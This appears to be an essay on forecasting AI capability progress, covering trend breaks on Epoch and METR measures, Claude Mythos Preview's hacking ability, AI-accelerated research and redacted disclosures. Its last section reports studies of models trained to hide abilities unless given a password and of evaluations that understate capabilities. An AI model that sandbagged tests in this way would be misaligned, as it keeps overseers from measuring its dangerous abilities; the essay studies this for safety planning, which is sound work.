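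Different people sometimes make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas drew on a list of 148 inventions that several people had made separately at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought inventions were inevitable once the preconditions were in place. Robert Merton went further in 1961. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", made independently by more than one person, and that those made only once need special explanation. For example, Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unknown when he died, and other scientists later made them again.

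Merton (1963) noted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that we usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many people have to search before success becomes likely. He warned that funders who support only one team to avoid duplication might prevent a discovery that had seemed inevitable.

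A list of examples also can't show how common multiple discovery is. The blogger mattsclancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews attempts to measure it and estimates the rate at about 2 to 3 per cent of academic papers. If a missed discovery had a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being made each year, the chance that nobody would make it within 20 years would be 54 to 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, that chance would fall to 12 per cent. The higher rate may be more realistic for ideas that look important beforehand, because they attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

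This is awkward for accidental discoveries, since nobody was looking for them. mattsclancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, and many accidental discoveries are of that kind.

The record in deep learning is mixed. Two groups found adversarial examples independently, and several people came across step-by-step prompting within weeks of getting access to GPT-3. But double descent appeared in print several times over 29 years before it became widely known. Merton observed that a field can overlook a published discovery, but is more likely to notice one that is made repeatedly.

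Twenty teams also amount to fewer than twenty independent searches if they share the same habits. If they all stop training when the test loss starts to rise, they will all miss grokking.

### When the averaging fails

Averaging works badly if the gains are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large finds dominate the total. If the chance of a gain larger than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^1.5, the variance of the gains is infinite, and halving the relative spread of the total takes about eight times as many finds instead of the usual four.

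A smooth record can mislead forecasters if it is too short to include rare, large finds. If a field gets half its progress from ten small finds a year and half from one enormous find every ten years on average, about 61 per cent of five-year periods will contain no enormous find. A forecaster who fits a line to one of those periods will see steady progress at half the long-run rate.

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in the costs they studied. AI may be different, because much of its measured efficiency gain came from the transformer. But the transformer's advantage grew with training budgets, so its effect on the trend was probably spread over several years.

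Finds that depend on one another cause a similar problem, because they arrive in bunches. If the ten small finds come as two groups of five, with one find in each group making the other four possible, the one-year spread rises from 45 to 77 per cent.

Language models' skills seem to build on one another. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Some tasks combined others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. Tasks also appeared in a similar order across models, with an average correlation of 0.81, but only when the researchers counted a task as having appeared once accuracy reached a fixed level.

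That common order could help forecasters, because one model's history is some guide to the next one's. It also means a single missing skill could delay several abilities, which might then appear close together once a model learned that skill. Michaud and colleagues treated their quanta as independent, but acknowledge that a hierarchy might be more realistic.

The amount of search can change too. Twice as many teams might make finds twice as often, so a trend fitted while a field was growing will be too steep if the field stops growing, and too shallow if the number of searchers jumps, for instance because AI systems join the search.

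Wright's law can allow for effort because it forecasts from total production so far instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that they usually err in the same direction by similar amounts. This may be because production of most of the technologies studied grew at a fairly steady rate, which makes the methods hard to tell apart. If so, the comparison doesn't show which would do better after a sudden change in effort.

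Finally, a field can run short of things to find. If 100 finds remain and each has a 10 per cent chance of being made in any year, the field will make about ten in the first year but fewer than four a year a decade later. Sometimes the limit is physical. Farmer and Lafond note that coal plants are typically about a third efficient, so even raising that to two thirds would only be a twofold improvement. Solar panels improve that much in about seven and a half years.

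For language models, the limit may be the supply of text. In the quantization model, a network needs a certain number of examples to learn each skill. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating the same text doesn't create new rare skills, so making the model larger helps less when there isn't enough new text. This limits one way of training, and developers have already avoided part of the limit with reinforcement learning.

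## How have forecasts fared when surprises came?

The record of general AI ability covers only a few years, whereas records of transistor and solar panel costs go back decades, but it already shows one clear change in the rate of progress. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known capability index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score among models without built-in reasoning rose by about 6 points a year. Reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024.

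### A line that bent in 2024

A forecaster who extended the older trend line would have expected a top score of about 146 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, scored 174. Of the 28-point difference, about 5 points came from a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and about 17 came from the steeper slope afterwards. The other 6 are because Fable 5.2 scored above the newer trend line.

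The change was hard to foresee from the scores. GPT-4 had the top score for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the next leader, Claude 3 Opus, beat it by only a third of a point. Someone fitting a line to the scores in early 2024 would have seen almost no progress.

Epoch AI's estimate of when the slope changed depends on the method. An earlier Epoch analysis put the break in April 2024, with progress rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October of that year. The April date is hard to explain by reasoning models, because the first one came out five months later. But the earliest scores are uncertain, and if the analysis fitted a continuous line with one bend, the bend may have been placed too early to account for the jump.

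Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides the best evidence for the link. It compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted four measures of ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models, checked its predictions for later ones (mainly those of the next six months), then added another model to the fit and repeated the process. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on the general index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other.

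A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't trained models to work under these limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

This evidence doesn't show what caused the speedup. Over the same few months, developers began using more computing power per answer and much more reinforcement learning, and Epoch acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of these changes. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That is consistent with reinforcement learning having caused the speedup, but it doesn't show whether progress in other abilities sped up as much.

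The newer line has done better so far. Epoch fitted it to record-setting models up to June 2026, and it predicts a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90 per cent interval from 164 to 174. At the end of August the top score was about 2.5 points below the line, or nine weeks behind. Ten weeks later, Fable 5.2 was 6 points above it, or about five months ahead. Anyone watching the chart could have concluded that progress was slowing, then that it was accelerating, before the end of the year.

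One model at the edge of the interval is weak evidence of another break. Scores also change when Epoch re-estimates the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and Epoch later gave it 169. If a similar revision accounts for 3 of Fable 5.2's points, its lead over the line shrinks to two or three months. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

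### One series, three doubling times

METR's time horizons show how much a forecast can depend on where the fit begins. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points. METR (2026) re-estimated the series in January 2026 with more tasks. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 5 hours 20 minutes. Extending that figure at each of METR's fitted rates gives very different forecasts.

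| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 120 hours |

Part of the acceleration came from the new tasks. METR's old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better, but METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

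On 14 January 2026, a forecaster now at METR predicted that AI time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, so the prediction already allowed for some acceleration. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), the same forecaster called it much too conservative. METR had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The forecaster now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

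The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself. The forecaster gave more weight to results on individual tasks, where Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

It is hard to say how wrong the January forecast was. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had in May. The later update added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the horizon it measured isn't quite what was forecast.

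### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Sceptics said Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests.

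Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks into one scale, using a modified form of its general index, and fitted a straight line to the top scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), which would have predicted a model as good for about November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

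Some sceptics saw no gap because they had used scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, which scored close to GPT-5.5. Others had used tests on which both models were near the maximum. The gap became clear after testers tried the April version on newer and harder benchmarks.

The size of the lead is less certain than its existence. The line covers little more than a year, and the two intervals overlap. Epoch took many of the scores from developers' reports and read some off published charts. For one benchmark, it had to assume what share of the problems a perfect model could solve, but it found that any share of 50 per cent or more gave much the same answer.

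Government tests gave similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. No model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It finished the whole exercise in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The simulation had no defenders, so these results don't show how the model would do against a well-protected network.

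Nearly all of these scores concern exploiting software flaws. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding them, because Epoch knew of no public benchmark for this that models had not already saturated. The real-world figures are high but ambiguous. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. In June they disclosed about 1,500, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

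But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on them. AISLE, a security company, says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other users reported fewer false alarms and better judgements of which flaws mattered, so the model's clearest advantage in this work was probably that it wasted less of people's time.

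### Was the skill trained in?

Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these hacking skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, a forecaster would have needed to know how such improvements affect hacking ability, and no published formula describes that.

The obvious alternative is that Anthropic did use reinforcement learning on security tasks. These tasks suit the method because a computer can easily check whether an attempt succeeded, there is plenty of open-source software to practise on, and a company that already tests its models for dangerous skills has much of the equipment. The gains fit this explanation too, since the model improved most at security, a good deal at programming and less at most other things. This is an outsider's inference, with no evidence from Anthropic's training records.

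The same pattern would appear if hacking were mostly a matter of programming well for a long time, which is roughly Anthropic's explanation. The general index doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, was within about half a point of the general trend, but it is a different model. A better test would be to train two copies of one model, leave security tasks out of one copy's training, and compare them. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, Anthropic's statement deserves some weight because the company knows what it trained on, though the word "explicitly" allows for the possibility that ordinary programming exercises included security problems.

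The dispute matters more for the next forecast than for classifying this one. Mythos Preview is an overshoot on either account, because Anthropic and AISI were both already measuring hacking ability and expected it to rise. It is a less clear overshoot if nobody at Anthropic was trying to improve the skill.

### What people expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks for the following June. One benchmark was MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 per cent.

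| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Resisting adversarial examples | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecast for MATH was off by almost 38 points. Google's model Minerva set the record on the last day of the month. According to its published results, PaLM, the model it was built on, scored 8.8 per cent. Further training on scientific and mathematical text, with solutions written out step by step, raised that to 33.6. Having the model solve each problem many times and give the most common answer added the last 17 points. So the forecasters missed both planned training on the right data and a way to get better answers from a finished model without training it further. The result on adversarial examples is a useful check, because the forecasters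 expected more progress there than occurred.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with specialists and superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests). In 2025 it scored the questions whose deadlines had passed.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
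| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A period of fast progress makes all four outcomes more likely, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' error as one large mistake about the pace of AI than as four separate ones. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. The specialists made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

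Researchers have shifted their forecasts in the same direction. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2022, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. The change shows that recent progress surprised researchers, but neither date has arrived, so we can't yet tell whether either forecast is right.

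Individual experts have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, but AI's effect on a profession depends on much more than test scores.

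### From 5 to 98 per cent

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch, which runs the test, declared it finished.

Despite this apparently enormous jump, GPT-6 Astra's first score on the general index was within a point of the trend. A benchmark score can jump while overall ability stays on trend because a benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. The index assumes that a model's score on any test follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises, so steady progress in ability raises the score from near zero to near perfect fairly quickly.

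The odds of success show this better than the percentage. They rose 770-fold in 14 months, from 1:19 to about 41:1, doubling roughly every six weeks. At exactly that rate, the score would have been about 12 per cent after two months. A forecaster who drew a straight line through those first two scores would have predicted about 54 per cent for September 2026, while one who extended the growth in the odds would have been right.

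In practice, that forecaster would have needed to know the growth rate beforehand. A first score of 5 per cent on 50 problems means only two or three were solved, so one more or one fewer would have changed the starting odds considerably. The forecaster also couldn't have known in July 2025 how hard the remaining problems were for a machine.

### AI models as forecasters

AI models have read far more of the scientific literature than any person, which might help them forecast better. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on CUSP, a set of questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines. For each model, the main results cover advances that came after its training data ended.

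The models were good at recognising how an advance would come about. GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four plausible ones 79 per cent of the time. When asked whether a specific advance would happen by a certain date, the models were right between 45 and 53 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance and below the 57 per cent they would have scored by always answering "no".

One question was about a finding on how certain drugs could strengthen morphine's effect in mice without some of its side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted that the finding wouldn't be made by December 2025, on the grounds that such a narrow result was unlikely. It then answered yes to an altered, false version of the claim. When asked for a date, it predicted November 2029, almost four years too late.

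Every model's dates were too late on average, by 5 months for Llama 3.3 and by 36 months for GPT-4o. Some of that error comes from the design of the test. It includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a model that sensibly spread its guesses over the next ten years would be too late on average. Llama 3.3 was the best of the six models at predicting dates but the worst at picking methods, which suggests that a habit of naming early dates helped it more than understanding did.

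Letting the models search for material from before their cut-off improved their forecasts but didn't fix them. Several stronger models have come out since GPT-5.4 was released in March 2026, so these scores may already understate how well AI can forecast. The scores suggest that a forecaster can know roughly which methods will work and still have little idea when they will.

### Sorting the misses

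| Forecast or trend | What happened | Size of the miss | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older index line, extended to November 2026 | 174 instead of about 146 | More than four years at the old rate | Overshoot, with a late-noticed ability behind it |
| Newer index line | 174 instead of 168 | About five months | Overshoot |
| Time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February | Not yet measurable | Overshoot |
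| Security index line | Mythos Preview above it | About seven months | Overshoot |
| MATH, June 2022 | 50.3% instead of 12.7% | 38 points | Overshoot, partly through better elicitation |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 67.5% instead of 57.1% | 10 points | Overshoot |
| Tournament questions, 2025 | Four outcomes rated unlikely | Average probability of 10% from superforecasters | Overshoot |
| Adversarial examples, June 2022 | 66.6% instead of 70.4% | 4 points | Progress slower than forecast |

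Most of the misses in the table are overshoots, and none traces directly to an accidental discovery. The most consequential miss does involve an ability that was noticed late, because reasoning models grew out of the step-by-step prompting that players found in GPT-3. But that ability had been public for four years by the time the index changed slope, and OpenAI had deliberately built a model around it. A forecaster in 2024 who missed the change misjudged how much reinforcement learning would add to a known technique.

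The table also favours overshoots, because people can score a forecast only if someone asked the question beforehand. The closest example to a scored forecast of an accidental discovery is the survey Betley's team ran on emergent misalignment, and even there the team had to include the real result in the list of possible findings.

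## Does AI-run research change the rate of surprise?

People ran the experiments behind nearly all the accidental discoveries described so far, and estimates of how often scientists get lucky are also based on research done by people. AI systems now do a growing share of research. In the random-arrival model, adding searchers speeds up discoveries only if the new searchers are as good at recognising them as the old ones were.

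### Twice as fast at one company

The best public evidence of faster research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

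The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that figure is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

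One such factor could be reinforcement learning. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later. That would also fit the lower figure for all developers, since their earlier trend already includes OpenAI's gains.

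dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. METR had rejected a jump alone as an explanation. Some acceleration seems likely on any of these readings, but the public data don't show how much of it came from AI doing research.

### Why a faster fall in loss is odd

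METR's other estimate, the sevenfold change in how fast OpenAI's loss is falling, is based on less evidence. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham had figures for 13 models over four years, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to these figures, so neither line has many points. The lines meet in February 2026, and the fit leaves out an internal OpenAI model.

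Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under these laws, each doubling of computing power removes the same fraction of the loss above its floor, so if computing power doubles at regular intervals, the loss falls by less each year.

Suppose the loss was 0.44 above its floor in early 2026 and the company had been removing 5 per cent of the remaining gap each year. The loss would fall by 0.022 in the next year, which matches OpenAI's old rate, then by 0.021 and 0.020. A fall of 0.156 in one year would remove 35 per cent of the gap, which takes about 8.5 times as many doublings of effective computing power (hardware and better algorithms together). If that power had been doubling every six months, it would now have to double every three weeks.

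The real floor is unknown. This is one of four difficulties with the measure that *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) takes from Pachocki's post. But under these assumptions the answer is more than seven for any floor. It's hard to believe that a company could keep that up for long, with or without AI researchers. This makes gw's explanation, that OpenAI applied two years of delayed improvements at once, quite attractive. If it's right, the fall should slow once the backlog runs out.

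Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what determines a model's capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and its reasoning model o3 had a score of 149, although their pretraining loss was roughly the same.

### What AI researchers find on their own

Faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. A direct test would ask models to invent a training method as good as one that people had devised but the models had never seen. METR's November tests of judgement provide less direct evidence. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

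Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally answered the questions rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and these researchers may have been stricter judges because they had their own answers.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that public records of discovery are uneven. Reports of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. But many of the new finds were minor. In curl, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had the lowest severity rating. Mathematics had probably sped up as well, but METR found the value of the new results hard to judge.

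METR found no clear acceleration in progress on seven optimisation problems, ranging from improving chess engines to compressing text. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and METR credits none of the gains in its series to AI. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system set the newest acknowledged record, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, but this gain wasn't exceptionally large compared with earlier ones in the contest.

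METR finds this puzzling, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January that a simple model, run at very little cost, beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. Heavy spending on using AI to look for security flaws may explain part of the difference between fields. Selective reporting may also explain some of it. METR (2026) warned in July that reports of AI contributions to hard optimisation problems are biased towards successes.

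### More experiments, more oddities

There is a good case that AI-run research will produce more accidents. The number of accidental discoveries in a year is roughly

finds = *n* × *a* × *s* × *f*

where *n* is the number of experiments, *a* is the share that give an odd result, *s* is the share of those oddities that someone notices, and *f* is the share of noticed oddities that follow-up work turns into a discovery. With 1,000 experiments, 2 per cent odd results, half of them noticed and a tenth of those leading somewhere, a field makes one find a year. Ten times as many experiments would give it ten.

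Making odd results quicker to follow up should raise *f*. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, and that METR put the human effort at roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent speed-up. At that rate, the average improvement, a 4.4 per cent speed-up, would have taken about 70 hours. Two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. People who have to spend that long testing a hunch will ignore most of the odd results they see.

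An AI agent can test a hunch overnight. METR's survey of discoveries quotes Anthropic's account of engineers with no formal security training who asked Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. A team could also deliberately train thousands of small networks for far longer than normal, whereas researchers discovered grokking around 2020 because someone forgot to stop a run.

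But running more small experiments won't help with methods that work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run but by a factor of 4 in one with 100,000 times as much computing power. Seeing the full benefit takes a large run, which is expensive whether a human or an AI designs it.

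### Who notices?

The gain from more experiments can also disappear if researchers notice a smaller share of the oddities. In the example above, if *s* fell from one half to one in twenty, ten times as many experiments would still give only one find a year.

In *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context*, first posted in 2014, Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues divide a serendipitous event into six phases: perception, attention, interest, explanation, bridge and valuation. For grokking, the test score has to appear in a log, and someone has to pick it out, think it worth pursuing, explain it, connect it to a wider problem and judge its value. The researchers think designers can't make a system serendipitous on demand but can raise its potential for serendipity.

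An agent working towards a fixed score may do only the first and last of these, recording everything and then valuing each result by whether the score went up. Such an agent would probably have missed emergent misalignment. If its reward had depended on how accurately models described themselves, it would have had no reason to follow up the strange answers that Betley's team noticed.

A fixed score can even prevent a program from reaching its goal, because selecting by score can discard the intermediate steps that lead there. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends lay close to the exit. Selecting the controllers that finished nearest the exit solved the harder maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting those that finished somewhere new, regardless of their distance from the exit, solved it in 39. The maze was small,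 though, and in a larger space a search for novelty alone might wander indefinitely.

Human researchers throw away odd results too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of simulated organisms that exploited bugs or evolved in ways nobody intended, and criticizes researchers for often treating such events as obstacles instead of results worth studying. So AI agents need only match people who often miss odd results, and they have some advantages, such as being able to read every log of every run, which no person would do. In one account of grokking, automatic tests first detected the change.

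An agent that reads everything helps only if its reports are reliable. A researcher who receives a hundred false alarms a week will soon stop checking them. A fairly cheap experiment would help settle the matter. Researchers could plant a known oddity in an agent's data, give the agent an unrelated goal, and count how often it reports the oddity and how often it reports things that aren't there.

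Optimisation problems aside, AI seems so far to be speeding up work towards checkable targets more than open-ended research. That should produce more overshoots. It could also produce more accidental discoveries in total because there are many more experiments, even if each is less likely to yield one.

### What outsiders can't see

Forecasters outside the companies may be unable to tell which of these is happening. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which is best.

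The redacted parts are some of the most useful for forecasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (Mowshowitz blogs as thezvi; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Forecasters can therefore see that progress has sped up, but not the reasons for expecting the faster pace to last.

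Public statements can also be less informative than the private ones behind them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below 2. The private version described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. A forecaster told "not yet 2" would have quite different expectations from one told "about 2", although both fairly describe 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

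Secrecy also makes a lack of public reports harder to interpret. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that its evidence did not adequately show that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research. That argument gets weaker as more of the research happens inside companies with commercial reasons not to disclose it. The flat public record on optimisation problems has the same weakness, since METR thinks AI companies may well be finding more efficient algorithms without disclosing them.

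Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, as quoted by METR, describes measures that limit the model's help with developing frontier language models, so tests of the public version may understate what Anthropic's own researchers can get from the model.

Companies sometimes disclose more. In a passage thezvi quotes, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though they would give competitors a clearer picture. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve and noted that companies rarely share such data. But companies choose what to release and when, and the delay matters more as progress speeds up. dprkay puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year. At that rate, if Anthropic keeps a new model private for three months, the public chart is about 7 points behind, compared with about 4 at the old rate.

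## What should safety planning assume about abilities nobody has noticed yet?

A developer that follows a safety framework tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It compares each result with a threshold above which the model needs stronger safeguards. If the result is well below the threshold, the developer keeps its existing safeguards until the next test. The gap between the result and the threshold is the safety margin, and a developer that relies on it is forecasting that no model will cross the threshold before the next test.

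A forecast that a model will stay below a capability threshold fails if progress jumps or if the model was already better than its score. If nobody has thought of an ability, nobody has set a threshold for it, so there is no safety margin to measure.

### A failed test proves little

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that has the ability may still fail if the prompt is bad, as GPT-3's early arithmetic scores showed.

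In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how far such a result can understate a model's abilities. They surveyed techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools, programs that call the model repeatedly, and choosing the best of several answers. They estimated that matching the gain from most of these techniques would have taken more than five times the training compute, and for some more than twenty times. Any extra training the techniques needed typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run. The survey covered published techniques, which are mostly ones that worked, so a typical attempt probably adds less.

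These gains are easier to compare with a forecast when converted to months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an example in which effective computing power grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about nine months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 16 months.

The newest large dataset suggests that the gap depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of models that had only been pretrained with the best scores reached after further training. The pretrained models were already close to the best on questions that mostly need knowledge, but far below it on competition mathematics and following instructions. Some larger pretrained models also scored worse than smaller ones, although the best scores after further training rose steadily with compute. A developer that tests a model early could therefore badly underestimate its reasoning,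 and might even misjudge which of two models is more capable. The dataset contains no tests of dangerous abilities, but hacking is probably more like mathematics than like recalling facts.

A small amount of training can reveal a hidden ability if testers know what to look for. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Finetuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. This is encouraging for known dangers, but testers can't write demonstrations of an ability they haven't thought of.

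Developers have sometimes left even well-known techniques out of their safety evaluations. In an October 2024 review, included in its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company found that some of its evaluations had been run without chain-of-thought prompting or without choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Still, the review came about four years after players of a text adventure had got GPT-3 to reason in steps.

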